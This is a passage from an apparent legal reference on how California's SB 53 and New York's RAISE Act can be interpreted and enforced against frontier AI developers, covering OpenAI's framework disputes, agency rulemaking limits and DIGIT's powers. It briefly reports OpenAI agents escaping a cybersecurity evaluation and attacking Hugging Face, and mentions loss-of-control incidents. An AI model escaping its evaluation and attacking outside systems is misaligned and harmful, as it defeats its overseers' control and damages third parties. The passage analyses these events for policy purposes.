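A similar argument broke out in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, both thought the model involved met the definition of Critical, the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's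 *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach Critical.

Two weeks later the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, this time based on the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in preview, then GPT-5.6 itself, then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The group objected particularly to the lack of an assessment for loss of control, which is a category in the Frontier Governance Framework but not in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI used to evaluate these models. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that the newer Frontier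 Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

The broad wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework seems to give the company only a partial defense in the second dispute. The framework says that OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the tiers for loss of control "exploratory", and does not expressly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for each model. But it also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk, and that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI did this for Astra, section 22757.12 required it to summarize the assessment and the results in its transparency report. If it did not, it would have to rely on the "where appropriate" qualification to explain why.

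The state's public action has concerned the July attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September and said the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The title page of the November lawsuit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the Unfair Competition Law (a general statute on business practices) and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

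### Limits on self-interpretation

Developers must review their frameworks every year, which prevents them from forgetting about the documents, but they need only update them "as appropriate", so a review can end with no changes.

A developer may weaken its framework as well as strengthen it. SB 53 gives the developer 30 days after making a material change to publish and justify it, so the public may learn of the change only after the company has begun to act on it. A developer that dropped a safeguard on June 1 could leave the old framework on its website until July 1. The statute does not specify which version binds the company during that month. The better reading is that the published version does, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the same framework it publishes.

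This rule could also apply to notes like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The note merely explained existing text if OpenAI's reading was correct, but it removed a requirement if the Midas Project's was. In the second case, the system card would not count as a modified framework. If the change was material and took effect with the note, OpenAI would have had until March 7 to publish a revised framework with a justification.

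Companies also decide who settles such questions internally. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and determines which are required. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the document does not define "material". Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision within the company on whether an ambiguous case is covered. These arrangements determine whose reading employees follow, but they do not bind the attorney general.

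The good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements applies only if the developer was both sincere and reasonable. It does not cover a far-fetched reading that an executive sincerely believes, or a plausible reading that the company does not itself believe.

The exception covers only statements. If a developer honestly and reasonably misreads its framework, omits a required test and announces that it has complied, the exception would protect the announcement, but section 22757.12 has no equivalent exception for omitting the test. Good faith might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

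A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check a commitment that still binds the company, although an investigator could later ask for the original.

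### Can developers write themselves out of liability?

Johnston told Nolan and Forlini that the law only requires companies to follow their own rules, and that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If so, a careful lawyer would advise a developer to promise as little as possible. In the example of the two developers, only the company with the stricter threshold faced a penalty.

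A framework can also include exceptions to its own requirements. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. If a binding framework contained this clause, a developer that met the conditions could reduce its safeguards without breaching the framework.

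Supporters of the approach think its flexibility outweighs its drawbacks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A fixed statutory test for hacking ability, for example, might have been out of date within months.

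Developers can achieve only so much through drafting. A developer cannot omit any of the ten matters or replace the statutory definition of catastrophic risk with a narrower one. Its duties to report critical safety incidents and to avoid misleading statements apply whatever the framework says. Rewriting a promise after breaking it should not excuse the breach, since nothing in section 22757.12 makes an amendment retroactive. A developer that weakens its framework must also publish a justification for the change. The prospect of customers, employees and legislators reading it may discourage some companies, but the statute does not require the justification to be good.

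The objection is therefore right that SB 53 largely leaves the level of safety to the developer, but it would be wrong to conclude that a developer can escape the Act altogether. Developers may have more latitude in choosing which document counts. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework applies "relevant parts" of its approach to specific regulatory obligations. The Frontier Governance Framework says that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond current legal requirements, and it omits the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level.

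OpenAI may have separated the Frontier Governance Framework from its older Preparedness Framework simply because California and the European Union require things that the older policy did not cover. The separation still affects what the attorney general can enforce. If OpenAI now released a model without a safeguard that only the Preparedness Framework requires, the attorney general would first have to show that this policy is part of the company's framework under SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework gives some support for that argument, because it says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. OpenAI would answer that the Preparedness Framework is separate from the document it named as its SB 53 framework.

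## Can any California agency issue a binding reading of SB 53?

No California agency can issue a binding decision in a dispute like the ones over OpenAI's frameworks. SB 53 gives three offices work to do, but it does not authorize any of them to define "catastrophic risk", set the level of detail in a framework or rule on what a developer has promised. The one power it grants to make regulations concerns federal incident-reporting rules and could settle a few questions, but only indirectly.

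### Cal OES

Cal OES works with the statute's terms more often than any other office. Section 22757.13, as reproduced by AGORA, requires it to set up a channel through which developers and the public can report incidents, and a confidential one for summaries of internal-use assessments. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. It may also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

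The section gives Cal OES no power to demand more information, order a developer to change a practice or impose a fine. If Cal OES suspects a company has hidden an incident, it can alert the attorney general, who may sue.

Cal OES still has to interpret the statute when it reviews incident reports. Starting in 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Suppose developers file 20 reports in a year, and eight clearly qualify. In the other 12, a model did something dangerous but caused harm far below 50 casualties or $1 billion, so they might qualify only as the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". If Cal OES counts all 20 as incidents, it has read that category to cover any harm, whereas if it counts only eight, it has read the category to require harm on the scale of those thresholds. Developers'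 lawyers would study either figure closely, but neither would bind a developer, the attorney general or a court.

Cal OES's rulemaking power is in subdivision (h), which lets it adopt regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow in place of California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to use this option, meeting the federal standard counts as compliance with section 22757.13, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer satisfies the conditions.

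Cal OES would have to interpret California's standard before deciding whether a federal one is equivalent. For example, a federal rule might match SB 53 except that it requires a report of a materialized risk only after more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The two would be equivalent on the threshold reading, but the federal rule would be too lax on the any-harm reading. If Cal OES designated it anyway, a developer that opted in and followed it would be complying with California law, unless a court struck down the designation. This is the closest SB 53 comes to letting an agency issue an authoritative reading.

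The route covers only incident reporting, not the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports. It also depends on a suitable federal document, and Governor Newsom wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, that federal action was not forthcoming. Lawmakers do not seem to have expected much rulemaking. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, says Cal OES would adopt regulations only "if warranted".

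California courts allow agencies the implied powers they need to carry out their express duties. Cal OES has to establish the reporting channel, so that principle might support a rule about how to submit a report. It would be difficult to stretch the principle to cover a rule on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". If Cal OES could already interpret the whole statute by regulation, lawmakers would have had little reason to grant it a separate power over federal equivalents.

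### The Department of Technology

The California Department of Technology advises the legislature on definitions but cannot change them. Its yearly recommendations cover the three terms that determine who has to comply: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". They do not cover "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" or undefined terms such as "material modification".

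SB 53 requires the department to consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to align with a federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. The department must also consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it, how complicated that judgment would be, and whether outsiders could check it. A computing threshold gives developers early notice because they plan their training runs in advance. It is harder for outsiders to check, because the public usually has to estimate how much computing a company used.

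Legislative staff described this role as offering "guidance to the Legislature". If the department recommended lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, a company whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 would not be covered until legislators amended the law.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), faults SB 53 for a lack of "updateability". This objection concerns the law's use as a national model and is weaker for California itself. As ARI points out, California's legislature is among those that pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, so a recommended change has a reasonable chance of becoming law there.

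### The attorney general, short of a lawsuit

The attorney general, currently Rob Bonta, has a smaller role outside court than in court. The office receives disclosures from employees protected by the whistleblower chapter and may share the disclosures with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

Starting in 2027, the attorney general must also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the disclosures the office has reviewed. The report could show what kinds of conduct people inside the companies believe to be illegal, but it need not indicate whether the attorney general agrees.

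SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to adopt regulations and no duty to advise developers.

### What lawmakers removed

The summer 2025 version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a much larger role. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have received the incident reports that now go to Cal OES. The attorney general could also have adopted regulations updating the definition of "large developer" by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. Until the office adopted a regulation, the bill's original definition would have applied.

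MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a commentary from a firm that tracks state legislation, observed that this would let the law evolve with the technology and also give the attorney general "a ton of power" over developers. However, if the attorney general concluded that companies with fewer resources, or companies well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal and could not bring those companies under the law by itself.

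The September amendments removed the rulemaking power and substituted the Department of Technology's recommendations. They also removed the requirement for independent audits.

| Bill | Who could change its coverage | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Government Operations Agency, by regulation | Annual |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | Attorney general, by regulation | Annual, from 2030 |
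| SB 53 as enacted | Only the legislature, after yearly recommendations | None |

The row for SB 1047 draws on the bill summary published by LegiPlex, which also describes a new Board of Frontier Models.

The audits would have tested whether a developer was complying with its own safety protocol, so auditors would have had to interpret what the protocol required. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an outside auditor with access to the company might have given an opinion on the disputed wording before anyone complained to the state.

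Both changes appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September list of amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the technology industry had lobbied before the bill was weakened.

This history shows that lawmakers knew how to delegate power and chose not to. Because they refused to let an agency adjust the bill's coverage, they probably did not mean to give one an unstated power to decide what counts as a catastrophe. A court might give this inference limited weight, since legislators drop provisions for many reasons, but the enacted text supports the same conclusion. The history does not show that lawmakers removed a power to define catastrophic risk, because the July bill never gave the attorney general one.

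Some of the bill's critics wanted clearer terms as well as lighter duties. In a letter reproduced in the floor analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the test for protecting whistleblowers, which refers to a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. They called these terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a "brightline threshold". The enacted law kept the wording and gave no agency the power to clarify it.

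### The privacy law did it differently

SB 53 has no counterpart to two provisions of an earlier California law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which gives residents rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them. Section 1798.185 of the Civil Code directed the attorney general to adopt regulations by July 1, 2020, to further the act's purposes. The original section 1798.155 also allowed any business to seek the attorney general's opinion on how to comply.

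The attorney general used the rulemaking power to fill gaps in the statute. For example, the 2018 act let consumers opt out of the sale of their data but did not specify whether a business had to honor a browser setting that sends an opt-out signal to every website. The 2020 regulations required businesses that collect data online to treat such a signal as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had ignored these signals. Sephora could have challenged the regulation in court, but the regulation was legally binding, unlike an opinion from the attorney general.

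The process also let businesses object to a reading before it took effect. In February 2020 the attorney general proposed guidance on when an internet address counts as "personal information", then withdrew it the following month after public comments. Later that year, voters approved Proposition 24, which created a separate privacy agency and transferred the rulemaking power to it.

A similar clause in SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose a definition of "material modification", hear from developers and their critics, and adopt a rule that every large developer had to follow.

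### Why an agency cannot simply publish guidance

An office without rulemaking power might still want to post its views online as guidance. Federal agencies often do this because federal law exempts interpretive rules from notice and comment. California has no such general exemption, so the list of frequently asked questions described at the start of this reference is riskier for a California agency than it may appear.

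Section 11340.5 of the Government Code bars a state agency from issuing, using or enforcing a guideline, bulletin, manual or instruction that amounts to a regulation, unless the agency has adopted it through the formal process. Section 11342.600 defines "regulation" broadly to include any standard of general application that an agency adopts to "implement, interpret, or make specific" the law it enforces or administers. A rule that violates the ban is called an **underground regulation**.

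The leading case is *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1996. State labor officials had a written policy, set out in an enforcement manual, on when California's overtime rules protected crews working off the coast. The court considered whether the officials intended the policy to apply generally, and whether it either interpreted the law they enforced or governed their procedure. It held that the policy was a regulation because it applied to a whole class of cases and interpreted the state's wage orders. The policy was void because the officials had not followed the required procedure for adopting regulations.

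The crews still kept their overtime, because the court interpreted the wage orders itself, without deferring to the void policy, and concluded that they applied.

If Cal OES posted on its website that "a catastrophic risk materializes as soon as dangerous model conduct harms anyone," the statement would probably be an underground regulation, because it would apply to every developer and interpret a provision that Cal OES administers. An agency with general rulemaking power could fix the problem by adopting the same statement after notice and comment, but SB 53 does not give Cal OES power to regulate on that subject, so it probably could not. A court could still independently read the provision the same way, as the *Tidewater* court did with the wage orders.

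One exception to the ban, in section 11340.9, lets an agency skip the formal process for a rule that embodies "the only legally tenable interpretation" of a provision. Cal OES could therefore explain that exactly 50 deaths are not "more than 50", or that a developer whose group had $400 million in revenue last year is not a large frontier developer. In *Morning Star v. State Board of Equalization* (2006), the California Supreme Court confined this exception to cases where the law can reasonably be read in only one way.

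The exception is therefore least useful for the questions developers most need answered. Reasonable people can disagree about whether 40 hospital intrusions are a "single incident" or whether halving the frequency of safety tests is a "material" change.

**Advice on a particular case** is safer because *Tidewater* distinguishes general rules from decisions in individual cases and advice to individual parties. Cal OES could tell one developer that the facts it had described did not require a report. If the attorney general later disagreed, the developer could use the advice as evidence of good faith, which might reduce the penalty. But SB 53 does not make the advice binding on the attorney general, and other developers might never learn of it.

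**Forms and their instructions** are also exempt, unless the law requires a regulation to support them. Cal OES can safely ask how many people an incident injured. But if its form rejected any report of a materialized risk with fewer than 51 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage, Cal OES would be imposing the threshold reading on everyone. A developer or member of the public could object that Cal OES had used the form to make a rule.

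Anyone may ask the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews California agencies' regulations, to determine whether a rule is an underground regulation, meaning one issued without the required rulemaking process. An interested person may also ask a court to declare the rule invalid. But both remedies require someone to object, and developers might prefer legally doubtful guidance to none, particularly if it were lenient. Improper guidance on an agency's website could therefore influence their behavior for years without having legal force.

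### Legal advisories and formal opinions

The attorney general can also publish a view of the law in a legal advisory. In January 2025, Bonta issued two advisories on AI, one about existing California laws and the other about health care. They summarized laws such as the Unfair Competition Law and gave examples of AI uses that might violate them. Neither interprets SB 53, which Newsom signed eight months later.

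A similar advisory on SB 53 could remind developers of their duties and identify practices that concern the attorney general. If it also took one side of a disputed question for all developers, they could argue that it was an underground regulation, because the attorney general enforces the statute.

Section 12519 of the Government Code requires the attorney general to give formal written opinions on legal questions to legislators, district attorneys, and certain state officers and agencies, when the questions relate to their offices. A developer cannot request an opinion, but a legislator could ask, for instance, whether the second category of critical safety incident requires more than 50 casualties.

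The attorney general has interpreted the privacy act in this way. In 2022, answering a question from Assemblymember Kevin Kiley, Bonta's office concluded that consumers' right to see their data extends to inferences that a business has generated about them internally. Such an opinion is public and explains its reasoning, but it does not bind developers or courts.

### The governor and the new auditing laws

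Newsom's September order is indirect evidence of how the state understands its own powers. It directed the Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, to recommend amendments to California's AI safety laws. Among other changes, it proposed updating the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" that large developers had recently reported. If Cal OES, which is part of the governor's office, could extend the definition by rule, Newsom could have asked it to begin that process, but he treated the change as a matter for legislation.

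The order does not establish that the existing definition excludes all those incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July incident. That seems right for the loss-of-control category but is less certain for the deception category, which requires no harm. A legislature may amend a definition just to remove doubt, so amending this one would not prove that the old wording was narrower.

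According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include expanded incident reporting and baseline safety standards that the state, rather than the companies, would set. These proposals do not change the meaning of SB 53.

Two other laws that Newsom signed in September could add more interpreters of SB 53. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes as "super-auditors" able to assess whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for these organizations by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

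The criteria will govern who may act as a certified auditor, not what SB 53 requires of a developer. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, and that an SB 813 audit would be relevant to liability, but not conclusive, in a later lawsuit over AI harm. Even if a certified auditor decided that a developer's framework satisfied SB 53, the attorney general could disagree.

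### What the agencies have published

The public material from Cal OES and the Department of Technology mostly explains how to send them information. As of August 2026, Cal OES's reporting page directed developers and the public to a secure portal but did not explain the law's terms.

A reader could mistake one passage on the page for a legal duty. It describes collective safety as depending partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That sentence comes from the legislature's findings in section 1 of SB 53. The sections that impose duties contain no general requirement to take due care, so the passage helps explain the law's purpose but adds no obligation that the attorney general could enforce.

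In May 2026, the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page listed the three definitions under review, and the department invited comments on each. It planned information sessions on how to submit comments and reserved the right to publish them with their authors' names. It would consider only comments submitted through its form before June 1. The comment period therefore ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the department must still take recent developments into account.

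The page contained no recommendations at that stage. California's register of agency reports showed no filing as of August under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

California has more power over some of the implementation choices that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list than over others. Cal OES can decide which incident reports to examine first, because the statute assigns it to review them. It can encourage more detailed frameworks but cannot require them by regulation. Michael Chen, one of those colleagues, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has someone familiar with these questions.

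The Department of Technology's first recommendations must reach the legislature by January 1, 2027, while Cal OES must produce its incident report and the attorney general must produce the whistleblower report "beginning" on that date. That wording may allow both reports to appear later in the year.

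## What can New York's financial regulator decide about the RAISE Act's meaning?

The RAISE Act lets DIGIT, an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), write regulations on the whole law. No California agency has that power under SB 53. DIGIT could probably settle the meaning of most of the Act's undefined terms for every covered developer. It could not change the figures that the legislature wrote into the Act, and it has clearer authority to ask developers for information than to tell them how safe their models must be.

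### The rulemaking clause

The regulator's rulemaking power comes from section 1429 of the General Business Law. The section's first sentence lets "the office" make "rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed" (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). The article is the entire RAISE Act, so the power covers the definitions as well as the duties.

Under the second sentence, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that more disclosure would help safety and transparency in a way that fits the Act's purpose. The examples include disclosing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. Without such a rule, a developer has to publish its framework but need not file it with the office.

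The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines "the office" as one within DFS that reports to the superintendent of financial services, who heads the department. The attorney general has no rulemaking power under the Act, but does under some other New York laws. The SAFE for Kids Act, which covers social media feeds for minors, provides that the attorney general "shall" make its rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026). Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT is only "authorized" to make rules "as needed", so a developer that wanted a definition probably could not force the office to write one.

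The wording leaves room for two disputes. A developer could argue that "may consider" lets DIGIT think about new reporting requirements and recommend them to the legislature, but not impose them. That reading is weak, because the phrase is in a section on rulemaking and a separate section already lets DIGIT recommend changes to the law. The developer would have a better argument that the second sentence covers only information, because it does not mention safeguards, testing standards or limits on releasing a model.

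### How DIGIT got the power

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also prohibited them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which started at 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Governor Hochul objected that December that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and lawmakers then committed to a new revenue threshold, lower penalties and an oversight office at DFS. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and that it passed the second chamber on March 11.

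The amendment's text only partly met Hochul's objection. It dropped the ban on deployment but kept California's undefined phrases, and it gave DIGIT the power to supply more detail. The contrast with SB 53, which Davis Wright Tremaine also draws, would help DIGIT in court because New York's lawmakers had California's law in front of them, kept its vague terms and added an office that could clarify them.

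### DIGIT's other tools

DIGIT can decide an individual case and impose a penalty only in registration matters. The penalty is $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

DIGIT must hold a hearing first, and it would have to interpret the Act to reach a decision. Suppose a developer earned $480 million last year and a related company earned $40 million. The developer alone falls short of the $500 million threshold, but it must register if the two companies are under common control, because their combined revenue is $520 million. DIGIT would decide what "control" means on those facts, and the developer could ask a court to review the decision. A developer that wrongly failed to register for a full year would owe $365,000.

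The penalty provision also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to someone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. Lawmakers almost certainly meant a frontier model operated by a large frontier *developer*, which is what the rest of the section covers. DIGIT could clarify the meaning with a one-sentence regulation.

DIGIT sets the form of the disclosure statement and may ask for more than the ownership and contact details the Act lists. For instance, it could ask how many computing operations a company used to train its largest model. From the answers, DIGIT would learn how developers apply the coverage thresholds to themselves.

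DFS must charge large developers **fees** that cover the cost of running the program, divided into "pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the program cost $6 million and three developers had revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, equal shares would be $2 million each. Shares proportional to revenue would be $3.6 million, $1.8 million and $600,000.

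**Incident reports and internal-use summaries** go to DIGIT, which may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. DIGIT therefore has some influence over which disputed incidents an enforcer hears about. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation.

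**Annual reports** from DIGIT will give anonymized incident totals, as Cal OES's will. Which incidents DIGIT counts may show how it interprets the Act's definitions.

**Federal standards** can replace New York's incident-reporting rules if DIGIT designates them by regulation, on much the same conditions as in California. Davis Polk (2026) notes that no such federal standard exists yet. The provision matters less in New York than in California because DIGIT can interpret the state's rules without a federal one.

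### The limits on New York agencies

A New York regulation may add detail to a statute but may not contradict it. In *Jones v. Berman* (1975), a case about emergency welfare payments, the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, explained that an agency cannot create a rule "out of harmony with the statute". This limit applies even when the legislature has worded the agency's power broadly.

An agency can also go too far without contradicting anything, by making policy that belongs to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals struck down restrictions on indoor smoking that the state's Public Health Council had adopted under a general power over public health. The court relied on four circumstances:

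- The council had traded health off against economic and social interests, for example by exempting bars.
- It had written a complete code with no legislative guidance, where an agency normally fills in details.
- The legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same subject.
- The council had not needed any special expertise in health to write the rules.

In 2014 the court used the same analysis to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks. It described the four circumstances as guidelines that a court need not weigh equally.

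DIGIT is in a better position than the Public Health Council was, because the RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk in some detail and a rule clarifying that definition would build on the statute's text. The third circumstance could still count against some rules. If DIGIT tried to restore the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, developers would point out that the legislature enacted that ban and then repealed it. DIGIT's expertise may also vary by subject. DFS has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, but it has no comparable record on biological weapons or on models that escape their developers' control.

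The closest precedent is *Independent Insurance Agents and Brokers v. Department of Financial Services* (2022), which DFS won. In 2018 DFS had amended its Regulation 187 to require insurance agents and brokers to act in the customer's best interest when recommending life insurance or annuities. Trade groups argued that DFS had exceeded its authority and that the rule was too vague for agents to follow. An intermediate court struck the rule down for vagueness in 2021, but the Court of Appeals reversed that decision, holding that the standard was clear enough and that DFS had acted within its powers.

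That decision helps DIGIT because it shows that DFS can turn a general statutory purpose into specific duties for an industry, and that a regulation can use words such as "best interest" without defining them by a formula. DIGIT could therefore define a "material" risk by describing what a competent developer should consider, and would not need to set a percentage.

The precedent has limits because DFS relied in the insurance case on long-standing powers over companies and agents that it licenses, and the Financial Services Law expressly lets the superintendent make rules *interpreting* the insurance law. DIGIT does not license AI developers, and it has a newer power to "implement" a single act. It should still be able to write definitions, since a power to implement a law ordinarily includes explaining its terms. The difference would matter more if DIGIT created a duty that the Act does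 not contain.

The State Administrative Procedure Act would also require DIGIT to publish its proposal in the *State Register*, explain the need for the rule and its likely costs, accept comments for at least 60 days, and respond to the main comments. If DIGIT changed the proposal substantially, it would normally have to publish the revised version for another 45 days of comment. A developer that objected to the final rule could ask a court to annul it as unauthorized, irrational or improperly adopted.

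### Could DIGIT define "foreseeable and material"?

New York's financial regulator could almost certainly define "foreseeable and material risk", because the RAISE Act uses the phrase without explaining it. A regulation could specify whose foresight counts, for example by basing the standard on what a reasonable developer would predict from the same test results. It could also require developers to consider severity as well as probability.

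A numerical test would be riskier. Suppose DIGIT decided that a risk is material if its probability multiplied by the number of deaths is at least one a year. The two attacks compared earlier, with 10 and 100 expected deaths, would both qualify if those were annual figures. But a 1% annual chance of an attack that would kill 60 people, or 0.6 expected deaths, would no longer count as material.

Critics of the rule could argue that it partly raises the legislature's threshold above 50 deaths. DIGIT could reply that "material" has to exclude some risks of every size. To be safer, DIGIT could treat the formula as one way to show that a risk is material and allow other ways.

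DIGIT could not interpret the Act as if either word were missing. A rule that covered every conceivable catastrophe, however remote, would contradict "foreseeable". A rule limited to catastrophes that are more likely than not to happen would include so few risks that the framework requirement would hardly apply to anyone.

### Could it add to the ten framework topics?

DIGIT has good legal authority to specify how a framework must address the ten topics already in the Act. The Act requires a description "in detail", and DIGIT could define by regulation how much detail is enough. It might require a developer to state each capability threshold, name the tests it uses and identify who decides whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts would probably not satisfy a rule requiring a developer to say when it does so.

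Adding an eleventh topic to the framework is harder to defend. Developers would argue that the legislature wrote a complete list, and that it could have added "any other matter the office requires", much as it did for disclosure statements. DIGIT would rely on its power to add publication requirements. It could reduce the legal risk by requiring a separate document instead of changing the framework.

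DIGIT's authority to add a requirement also depends on the requirement's subject. At a news conference in September, Hochul raised the possibility of safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. DIGIT could probably require a developer to publish whether and how it can shut down each of its models, since that is information about safety. Requiring every developer to build a shutdown mechanism would be setting a safety standard, which the Act does not clearly authorize DIGIT to do. A rule about election manipulation would have even less legal support, because the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

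A regulation about what developers must publish can also affect what they must do. The Act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so if a regulation validly required frameworks to include a shutdown plan, each developer would have to follow the plan it wrote. The developer would still decide what the plan contained.

### Could it change the 50-person threshold?

DIGIT cannot change the Act's casualty threshold by regulation, because the text specifies death or serious injury to "more than fifty people". The legislative history makes this even clearer, since lawmakers replaced the 2025 bill's figure of 100 with 50. If DIGIT thinks 50 is wrong, it can recommend a different number in its annual report.

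However, DIGIT could decide much about how deaths and injuries count toward the threshold of 50 without changing that number. It could define "serious injury", specify that deaths and injuries add together, and set out when several events form "a single incident". In the earlier case of the 40 hospitals, the 60 deaths would exceed the threshold under a rule that treated one agent's campaign as a single incident, but not under a rule that treated each intrusion separately.

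DIGIT might also get information about smaller events without calling them critical safety incidents. It could use its power to add reporting requirements to ask for a short report whenever a model escapes its developer's control and causes more than $1 million of damage, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would object that the legislature chose four kinds of reportable incident and included loss of control only when it causes injury. DIGIT could answer that the legislature also expressly allowed additional reporting. That answer seems right, but a court might be less likely to accept it if the new reports were so broad that the four categories no longer mattered.

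Such a rule would have two practical weaknesses. First, the Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records law but does not clearly exempt a new kind of report while DIGIT holds it. Developers would have to rely on general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets. Second, developers might not face a penalty for failing to file the new report. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to report an incident "as required by" section 1422, but that wording would not cover a report required only under section 1429. The attorney general would instead have to argue that the missing report was a document the developer had to transmit "under this article".

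The same principles give fairly predictable answers for some other rules that DIGIT might consider.

| Possible regulation | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any cut in the frequency of safety tests is a "material modification" | Valid | The Act does not define "material" |
| A catastrophic risk "materializes" when dangerous model conduct causes any harm | Probably valid | The words allow this reading, though the threshold reading is more natural |
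| Developers have 15 days to report incidents, as in California | Invalid | The Act sets 72 hours |
| A model counts as a frontier model above 10^25 operations | Invalid | The Act sets 10^26 |
| Every large developer must hire an independent auditor | Probably invalid | The Act requires a description of how developers use third parties, not an audit |

A valid regulation would bind both developers and the attorney general, who has set up an AI unit to enforce the Act. If DIGIT's rule clearly provided that a change was not material, the attorney general could not seek a penalty on the theory that it was. DIGIT could therefore narrow the attorney general's cases as well as strengthen them.

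### Guidance, letters and rulings

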